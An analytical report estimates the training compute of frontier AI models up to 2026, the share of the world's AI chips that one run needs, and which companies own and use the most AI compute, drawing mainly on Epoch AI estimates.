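Post-training is the phase after pre-training and includes reinforcement learning. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In the autumn of 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of about ten and get the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training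 and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor rough because the data were limited and the gain varies from test to test.

This explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it chose not to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training requires designing good training tasks and running many experiments, which take longer on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

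A second explanation is the supply of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. The run might have tied up half of OpenAI's chips for three months, leaving too few for experiments and serving customers. Josh You thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible". On this account, OpenAI was close to being a capable actor at 10^27 FLOP in early 2025 but had good reasons not to become a demonstrated one.

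GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 makes it harder to treat the frontier as a single level that rises with compute. Epoch AI finds that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of these models but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. A company could therefore produce one of the best models without enough chips for a record run, so counting only the actors able to match the largest run can leave out strong developers.

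Epoch AI expected the gap to close because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, tripling post-training would soon take about as much compute as tripling the whole run, so the gains available for little extra compute would run out within a year or so. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good data or training tasks could prevent this, and that the definition of training compute was becoming less clear. For example, if a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is debatable whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's total.

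### The models of 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't date that line, so it may be older than the latest data in its database. No research body appears to have estimated that any closed model of 2026 used more training compute than Grok 4. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that their developers don't release the parameters.

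The four methods of estimating training compute are hard to apply to the leading models. Developers don't publish the training compute of these models, and mostly don't publish the number of parameters and tokens. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, which improve their test scores by working longer on each answer. Epoch AI doesn't apply its method based on test scores to them, because their scores no longer have the usual relationship to training compute. The remaining method uses the number of chips and the training time, but outsiders who can see a data center being built can't easily tell which run it was used for.

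Forum writers have guessed at the missing figures. The most detailed guess is that the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. The estimate is based on electrical power. Each company probably had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. If it used 300 megawatts for one run, it could power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Either group performs about 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second, so running it for three months at 40% utilisation would give the estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

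Each step is reasonable, but none is evidence about a particular model. The result also depends heavily on the last assumption, utilisation. At the 15 to 35% that Epoch AI has assumed for pre-training on H800s, the same chips would deliver 4.7 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP (own arithmetic). The method's record is mixed. For models of 2025, it gives 6 × 10^26, close to the estimate for Grok 4. For models of 2024, it gives 2 × 10^26, whereas Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that year, is 1 to 5 × 10^25. Either the guess was several times too high or Epoch AI's range is too low, and there is not enough public information to tell which.

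By contrast, You told Transformer in late 2025 that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He and the forum writer both put the minimum for such a run at about 200,000 GPUs, but they differ on whether a company would commit that many to a single model so soon. Transformer also mentions suggestions that xAI had already reached 10^27 FLOP, but calls them dubious.

An analyst who infers the size of a training run from a company's chips will always find that the company has enough chips for the run. Guesses of this kind about Anthropic's or OpenAI's runs therefore provide no independent check on whether those companies have enough compute, though they can still help in judging other companies.

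### Growth, and a range for autumn 2026

The long-run growth rate is better established than the size of any recent run. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of notable models, a group that includes many smaller ones, has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Older estimates vary more. OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute of leading models had been doubling every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. In a 2022 analysis of a broader set of models, the doubling time was about six months, or fourfold growth a year.

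Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows fivefold growth. That figure is a trend over several years, and a year with few new estimates would hardly change it, so it isn't good evidence that growth continued after mid-2025.

The record's growth rate depends on the end date chosen. The record grew by a factor of 5.0 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, but by 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. If Grok 4 was still the largest run in September 2026, the rate since GPT-4 falls to 2.5 (own arithmetic). But the record has always moved in jumps. No new record appeared in the fourteen months between the releases of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3, and the gap from Grok 4 to September 2026 is the same length. The later gap is harder to interpret because outsiders have lost most of the evidence they would need to notice a new record.

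There are physical reasons to doubt much faster growth. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that training a model a hundred times larger every two years, which requires ten times as much capacity each year, is unrealistic. Doing so every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also notes that growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer.

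The best figure for the largest run as of mid-2025 is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run has grown four or five times a year since then, it would reach 2.8 or 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026 (own arithmetic). No public evidence points to a particular run that large, and You's forecast counts against it. A reasonable range for autumn 2026 is therefore 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, with 10^27 as a working figure. The lower end holds if no run has exceeded Grok 4's, and the upper end if growth has roughly kept to its long-run trend. The working figure is a judgement based partly on the forum guesses.

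At the upper end of the range, a 100-day run on H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation needs about 880,000 chips, six times as many as at the lower end. A moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute could be from 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic). Both estimates of GPT-4.5's compute are above the lower threshold, but the midpoint of its hardware estimate is just below the upper one.

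## Calculating the share of the world's AI chips that one run uses

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, needs 146,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The share of the world's chips that one run uses limits how many actors could attempt it at the same time. If it used half, at most two could. If it used 1%, there would be enough chips for a hundred such runs, and the number of capable actors would depend on how many chips each firm held.

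### Three ratios

Three different percentages describe a run's relative size, and they can differ more than fiftyfold for the same run.

chip share = chips busy with the run ÷ chips in operation

annual share = training compute of the run ÷ compute the whole stock could deliver in a year

largest model share = training compute of the year's largest model ÷ training compute of all models released that year

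The chip share is the most relevant figure for judging who could carry out a run, because a developer needs all the chips at once. The annual share doesn't account for the length of the run. For a 100-day run, the annual share is 100/365 of the chip share if the calculation assumes the same utilisation for the run and the stock. An easy mistake is to divide by the stock's peak speed, which at 40% utilisation makes the annual share 2.5 times too small.

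The largest model share is the training compute of a year's largest model divided by the total for that year's models. Kumar and Manning calculate it from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Their yearly values lie between about 10% and 50%, except in 2018, when a single image-recognition model accounted for 78%. In 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5 × 10^25 of the 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP that went into that year's models, or 37% (own arithmetic). Small models missing from the database hardly affect the ratio, since models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of the total in 2023, but an unreported large model would change it considerably. The denominator also leaves out experiments, unreleased models and all the computing used to serve customers, so a share of 37% doesn't mean that Google had 37% of the world's chips working on Gemini.

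### The size and growth of the stock

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips by adding up sales, which it infers mainly from company accounts and analysts' reports. The estimate covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and does not subtract retired chips. For most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

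By the end of 2025, 20 million H100e had been sold, but the number in operation depends on how long installation takes. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. The gap between sale and operation is longer if chipmakers book a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, as they may do. Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million in operation assumes a gap of one quarter. With a gap of two quarters, the estimate falls to 12 million.

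Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. The figure of 20 million followed in May. Both figures cover chips sold up to about the end of 2025, so the difference doesn't mean that the stock grew by a third in four months. The later figure has fuller data for the last quarter of 2025.

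Sales data give a better estimate of the world's total than a list of known computing clusters. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so dividing by its total would make a run's share look five to ten times too large.

Epoch AI's central estimates of quarterly sales add up to a stock of 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million at the end of 2024. Given 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock grew by a factor of 4.4 in 2024 and 2.9 in 2025 (own arithmetic). The 2024 growth factor is probably a little high, because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only that year. A trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022 gives annual growth by a factor of 3.3, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

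More recent growth figures are lower. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock can grow at a different rate from sales for a while. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the 13 million H100e sold in 2025, the stock will grow from 20 million to about 53 million, or 2.6 times (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's figure for the latest year's growth in 8-bit capacity is also 2.6. That rate is a better guide to the stock's current growth than the long-run rate of 3.3, which suits comparisons that reach back to 2022.

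### A worked example for the end of 2025

The table compares a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the three versions of the end-2025 chip stock. Our calculation assumes that the run lasts 100 days at 40% utilisation and uses 16-bit arithmetic.

| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100e | Chip share | Annual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 0.7% | 0.20% |
| In operation, one-quarter delay | 16 million | 0.9% | 0.25% |
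| In operation, two-quarter delay | 12 million | 1.2% | 0.33% |

For the middle row, 146,000 divided by 16 million is 0.9%. For the annual share, an H100 running at 396 trillion operations a second performs 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 16 million of them perform 2.0 × 10^29 FLOP. The run uses 1/400 of that.

Run length affects the chip share more than the choice of stock does. A developer that wanted to finish in 60 days would need 1.5% of the chips in operation, and one that took 270 days would need 0.3%. The annual share would be 0.25% in both cases, but it would double to 0.5% at 20% utilisation, because the whole stock would then deliver half as much compute in a year (own arithmetic).

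The annual share is also calculated as if the stock of chips were constant. With a one-quarter delay, the chips in operation grew from about 5 million H100e at the start of 2025 to 16 million at the end, averaging about 10 million. The run's share of the computation these chips could have delivered during 2025 is 0.4% rather than 0.25% (own arithmetic).

### Matching a run to the stock of its own time

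The 0.9% figure is right for a run of this size that started at the end of 2025, but wrong for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and must have trained on chips that were running in the months before. About 6.9 million H100e were in operation in March 2025, and Grok 4's run would have needed 2.1% of them. The error is larger for older models. GPT-4's run would need 0.04% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, but it needed roughly 2% of those in operation when OpenAI trained it.

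The table below compares each training run with the world's stock of AI chips at the time (own calculations). It assumes that chips took one quarter to install from 2023 on, and that every run lasted 100 days at 40% utilisation and used 16-bit arithmetic.

| Run | Date of stock | H100e in operation | H100s needed | Chip share | Annual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mid-2022 | 0.3 million | 6,100 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
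| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Mid-2023 | 0.6 million | 14,600 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Grok 3 | End of 2024 | 5.0 million | 135,000 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4 | March 2025 | 6.9 million | 146,000 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Largest run of 2026, if 10^27 FLOP | Mid-2026 | 27 million | 293,000 | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The first row took the most guesswork. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so the run should be compared with the chips that existed in mid-2022. But Epoch AI's sales data omit chips sold before 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. At that rate, the 270,000 H100e that Nvidia sold in 2022 made up 57% of its year-end total, which was therefore about 480,000 H100e. Six months earlier, the total was about 310,000. Including Google's chips would raise that figure and allowing for an installation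 delay would lower it, so 0.3 million is a rough value. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used equal about 7,900 H100e, which would make GPT-4's chip share 2.6% (own arithmetic).

The mid-2023 date for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in December 2023, is an assumption, and the stock includes about 0.2 million H100e for chips sold before 2022. The date for Grok 3 has better support. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre held 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, when xAI released the model. The formula's average of 135,000 chips lies between those two figures.

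Both numbers in the last row are projections. The figure for the chip stock is based on the assumption that sales in early 2026 were 2.5 times those of a year before. The figure for the run's compute is a working figure from a range of 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which gives a chip share of 0.5% to 3.3%.

The largest training run grew 24-fold from 2022 to 2025, but its share of the world's AI chips stayed between 2 and 3%. The differences within that range are too small to be meaningful, because the estimates of the runs and of the chip stock could each easily be off by half. A fall in 2026 is plausible but far from certain, because the range for that year covers all the earlier values.

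The share can fall a long way between record-setting training runs. By the end of September 2024, 3.6 million H100e were in operation, and a run of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's size would have needed only 0.4% of them. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 by then, and the hardware estimate of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP puts that run's share at 2 to 3% as well (own arithmetic).

The size of single sites may explain the steady share. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre passed 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025. On each date, the largest site held slightly over 3% of the chips in operation (own arithmetic). A developer that trains at one site can't use a larger share, however many chips it has elsewhere. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, somewhat faster than the total stock of chips is growing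 now, so the limit may be rising slowly.

The three ratios also differ widely in the Gemini row. The run used 37% of the training compute of that year's released models, about 2.4% of the chips in operation while it lasted, and 0.7% of what those chips could deliver in a year. Training all the models in Kumar and Manning's total for 2023 used less than 2% of a year's capacity (own arithmetic). The remaining capacity went to experiments, serving users, recommendation systems and other products, and models outside the database, and some sat idle.

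### How the share changes over time

The number of chips a run needs is proportional to its training compute and inversely proportional to its length. If utilisation and precision stay the same, it follows that

growth of the chip share = growth of training compute ÷ (growth of the stock × growth of run length)

For the annual share, run length drops out. The table gives the factor by which the chip share changes each year (own arithmetic).

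| Largest run | Stock grows 3.3 times a year | Stock grows 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 5 times a year, same length | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Grows 5 times a year, length grows 1.4 times | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Stays the same size and length | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In Epoch AI's trend, the compute used by the largest training run grows 5 times a year. If that continues while the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3 times a year and run length keeps growing at its recent rate, the share of the stock that the largest run uses barely changes. Most of the added compute comes from the larger stock and longer runs. Once runs stop getting longer, the share rises by half each year.

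If the largest training run stops growing, its share of the world's AI chips falls by 70% a year. Starting from Grok 4's 2.1% in March 2025, the share a year later would be 3.2% if the largest run had grown fivefold and 0.6% if it hadn't grown. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which happened.

In the stalled case, a run of fixed size quickly comes within reach of more firms. The world's stock of AI chips had room for about 47 simultaneous runs of Grok 4's size in March 2025 and about 110 at the end of that year (own arithmetic). These are upper limits, since many of the chips sit in small clusters or do other work.

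The growth rates are uncertain enough to change the conclusion. If the largest run's compute grew 4x a year and the chip stock grew 4.1x, the annual share would stay about level. If they grew 6x and 2.7x, the share would more than double every year (own arithmetic). The choice of dates also matters. Measured by release date, record training compute grew 5x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, but OpenAI released GPT-4 months after training it. By the dates in the table, record compute grew only about 3.4x a year and the chip stock about 3.1x (own arithmetic), so the share hardly changed.

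### The collision that CSET projected

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked how long the largest training runs could keep growing before they used up the world's supply of chips. It extended the trend OpenAI had found for 2012 to 2018, when training compute doubled every 3.4 months. If that trend continued, by December 2025 training a single model would require every GPU in every data centre for three years.

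CSET made a rough estimate of the supply of chips. Nvidia was selling about 75 million GPUs a year and earned 37% of its revenue from data centres, so CSET assumed that 37% of the units, or 28 million, went there. Nvidia had about 80% of the market, so the total from all makers was about 35 million chips a year. CSET assumed that each chip would last three years and run at an effective 163 trillion operations a second. That gives 105 million chips in use, and a run using all of them for three years would total about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP (own arithmetic).

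The largest known training run at the end of 2025 was about 3,000 times smaller than the projected run of 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The projection failed because training compute grew four or five times a year instead of more than eleven, not because chips were unexpectedly abundant. CSET had warned that its supply figure was probably too high, because data-centre chips cost more than consumer ones and so make up a smaller share of the units sold. The fleet it assumed was about 2.7 times as powerful as the real one at the end of 2025, and the real fleet would need about eight years to complete the projected run (own arithmetic).

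It would be unfair to call this a failed forecast, because CSET was arguing that the trend couldn't continue. It suspected that the slowdown had already begun, since GPT-3 was below the trend line. It also estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is within a factor of two of the later estimate for GPT-4. CSET's judgement that progress would come to depend more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute has held up less well. The record for training compute has grown 24-fold since GPT-4, and more and faster chips made most of that growth possible.

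CSET pointed out that a tenfold error in the supply estimate would move the collision by only a year. That holds when demand grows more than elevenfold a year and supply is fixed. When both grow and the share rises by only 50% a year, the same error moves the date by five or six years (own arithmetic). A projected collision date is therefore much less reliable today than CSET's reasoning suggests, even with better data on chips.

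Epoch AI made a related argument in May 2026 about developers' total chip use, which is much larger than that of any single run. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's stock and both rates continued, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. On this account, developers' combined demand for chips limits the largest runs, and could do so while a single run still uses only a few per cent of the stock.

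## Listing which firms own and use the most compute

The largest known training run needs only around 1% of the world's AI chips, so the number of firms that could attempt one depends on who holds the chips. Epoch AI keeps one list of the firms that own these chips and another of the developers that use them, both with figures for the end of 2025.

### Owners

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates for the five hyperscalers, and Epoch AI's methodology gives the figures for the other named companies. I calculated the shares and the last row using a world total of 20 million H100e sold.

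| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 million | 3% |
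| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 16% |

The five hyperscalers together hold about 14.3 million H100e, or 71% of the total, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the last quarter of 2025. Another Epoch AI summary put the share at about two thirds. Google leads because of its own chips, called TPUs, which provide about 3.7 million H100e. Its Nvidia chips provide only 1.2 million, less than Meta's 1.8 million. Meta and Microsoft also design chips, but Epoch AI leaves these out because the volumes are small.

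Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, but it says its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half is divided. Based on these estimates, Epoch AI attributes about 21% of the revenue in 2025 to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from the analysts' 11% because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while the company was expanding in AI.

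A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers get a discount. If the hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, then

hyperscaler's chips per dollar ÷ average chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is about a half and the discount d is between 5 and 10%, the ratio is 1.03 to 1.06, so Microsoft's 21% share of revenue corresponds to about 22% of the chips (own arithmetic). An error in the discount therefore matters much less than an error in the revenue share.

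Two owners' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise both owners' figures. Epoch AI uses "owner" to mean the company that controls the chips, so it credits xAI with all of the Colossus 2 data centre, although outside investors own part of it.

### Users

The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's division for frontier AI, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI. "Use" covers research, training and serving customers, and includes idle chips available to the developer.

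| User | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

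OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the uncertainty. Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000 with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, which includes a one-in-three chance that part of a second block of chips at Colossus 2 was already running at the end of the year.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about half if it takes two quarters (own arithmetic).

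### How power and spending become a chip count

Developers rarely say how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their totals from what they do disclose, mainly electrical power and spending. Each step of the estimate has an uncertain input, which Epoch AI represents as a range. It then picks a random value from every range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The published figure is the median of the results, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

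The estimate for OpenAI has the best starting point, because the company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this figure is the power available to the computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads. After allowing for this, for rounding and for possible errors in OpenAI's own count, Epoch AI estimates 1,950 megawatts, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

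The next step is to convert megawatts into chips. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and networking, so one megawatt runs 688 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides 1,211 H100e (own arithmetic). The total depends on how new OpenAI's chips are. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. This gives nearly 900 H100e per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total.

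Spending provides a check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The agreement between the two estimates for 2025 makes it less likely that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. If it did, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power implies 384,000 H100e and spending implies 506,000.

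The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main input is a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI has an interest in how its competitor looks. Epoch AI widens this figure to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also has to guess how much of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the compute estimate by only 15%.

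Anthropic's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2025 doesn't fit the memo well. It was 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be about 730,000 H100e (own arithmetic), below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. But an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, had about 470,000 H100e, and an Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000, probably served Anthropic too. A total of 730,000 would leave very little for the Google and Nvidia chips that Anthropic also rented in significant numbers. The higher figure is more plausible, and the low spending may mean that much of the capacity arrived late in the year or that Anthropic's chips were cheaper.

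The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in whether they include the computing that cloud partners use to sell their models. Epoch AI counts this computing for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for it, and it makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Epoch AI leaves out the equivalent computing at Microsoft because OpenAI didn't pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%.

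SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because the company has said how many chips its two main sites hold. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, which together equal about 276,000 H100e. The first block at Colossus 2 added 278,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty is about when the next block started running and how much compute SpaceXAI rented elsewhere.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

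The top of the interval is 2.5 times the bottom for Google DeepMind, 2.7 times for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 1.7 times for OpenAI (own arithmetic). Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google and Meta own, but not how the companies divide them internally.

For Google, Epoch AI starts with 4.98 million H100e and estimates that 3.42 million were in operation. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Some of that half still belongs to DeepMind, because Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through the cloud division. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

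3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

The two shares are mostly guesses. If they were 20% and 40%, DeepMind would have 1.0 million H100e, and if they were 60% and 80%, it would have 2.4 million (own arithmetic). Varying the shares while keeping the number of chips fixed therefore covers nearly the whole published interval.

Other evidence narrows this only a little. SemiAnalysis has estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training. If cloud customers took half, only 10% would be left for the consumer versions of Gemini and everything else Google does, including search and advertising, so the two figures are probably not both right. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mainly shared AI research. This weakly suggests that DeepMind had about 1 million H100e for research and training, but the amount also covers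 salaries and data, and Google's computing costs per chip are hard to know.

Meta's figure has the same weakness. About 1.72 million of its H100e were in operation, and Epoch AI estimates that 52% of them went to the frontier AI division, with an interval of 33 to 81%. Most of the rest is used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, which is probably very profitable. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but much capital spending isn't on AI, so the statement doesn't show how Meta divides its AI compute. Later that year Meta hired heavily for frontier AI, and its chief executive promised the new division "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI calls its range for Meta "pretty rough". It adds about 91,000 H100e for computing that Meta may have rented from other companies, though the true number could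 be zero.

### Why the two lists cannot be added

Adding the five hyperscalers' 14.3 million H100e to the five developers' 6.1 million counts most of the developers' chips twice, because the hyperscalers own them. The sum of 20.4 million is more than all the AI chips ever sold, even before including China, CoreWeave or anyone else (own arithmetic).

An analyst who adds up compute across companies can even count the same chip three times. Microsoft rents some chips from CoreWeave and then rents capacity to its own customers, so those chips can be included in what CoreWeave owns, what Microsoft can offer and what Microsoft's customers use.

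Dividing a figure from the user list by one from the owner list can also mislead, because the owner list mostly counts chips when the chipmaker books the sale, while the user list counts chips in operation. DeepMind's 1.58 million is 32% of what Google had bought but 46% of what Google was running, so the 32% figure understates DeepMind's share of Google's working capacity.

A table with owners in the rows and users in the columns would avoid double counting because each chip would appear in only one cell. Outsiders can fill in a few cells, such as the 500,000 to 700,000 H100e that Anthropic probably used at Amazon's two sites, but they would have to leave most of the others blank.

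### The next tier

The user list covers only American developers. Epoch AI says its research has not yet gone further, and it intends to add Chinese laboratories. Its owner list combines all Chinese companies into one category. To match SpaceXAI using officially bought chips, one Chinese company would have needed nearly 60% of the compute in that category (own arithmetic).

Smuggled and rented chips make that comparison less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The official Nvidia total since 2022 is only about 400,000 H100e, with Huawei supplying much of the rest. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ByteDance is an Oracle customer, but there is no estimate of how much it uses. A Chinese developer could therefore have been among the top five users at the end of 2025, though no public evidence shows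 that one was.

Microsoft and Amazon both train their own large models, but how much compute their teams have is unknown. Epoch AI considers these efforts less mature than Google's or Meta's but thinks they could still have a lot of compute because the companies are so large. One tenth of Microsoft's fleet would be about 350,000 H100e, more than half of what SpaceXAI used (own arithmetic).

Specialist cloud companies own many chips but mostly rent them out. CoreWeave, the largest, had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with 781,000 in operation. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of its revenue that year. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined. If so, probably none of those 15 comes close to SpaceXAI's holding.

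Most of the 3.3 million H100e in the table's last row still have no named owner. Some belong to Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, using its own conversion method. Others belong to national AI projects, which accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies usually own these projects, even when a government promotes them. The row probably also includes smuggled chips, because most of those seem to have passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies.

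### One contract and two lists

Anthropic entered 2026 short of compute. Its chief executive said that revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On 6 May, it announced a rental of Colossus 1 that gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The rental costs $1.25 billion a month and includes an undisclosed part of Colossus 2.

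*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. These problems apparently gave SpaceX reason to rent out the site. If the report is right, SpaceXAI's total for 2025 overstated the compute it could have used in a single training run.

The table shows how the contract alone would have changed the end-2025 figures. It moves 280,000 H100e, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1, and leaves out the part of Colossus 2 (own arithmetic).

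| Entry | Before, H100e | After, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic as user | 1.19 million | 1.47 million |
| SpaceXAI as user | 0.62 million | 0.34 million |
| SpaceX as owner | 0.55 million | 0.55 million |

Anthropic goes from about twice SpaceXAI's compute to more than four times as much, but the list of owners doesn't change. An analyst who credited SpaceX's whole fleet to SpaceXAI and also used Anthropic's new total would count Colossus 1 twice.

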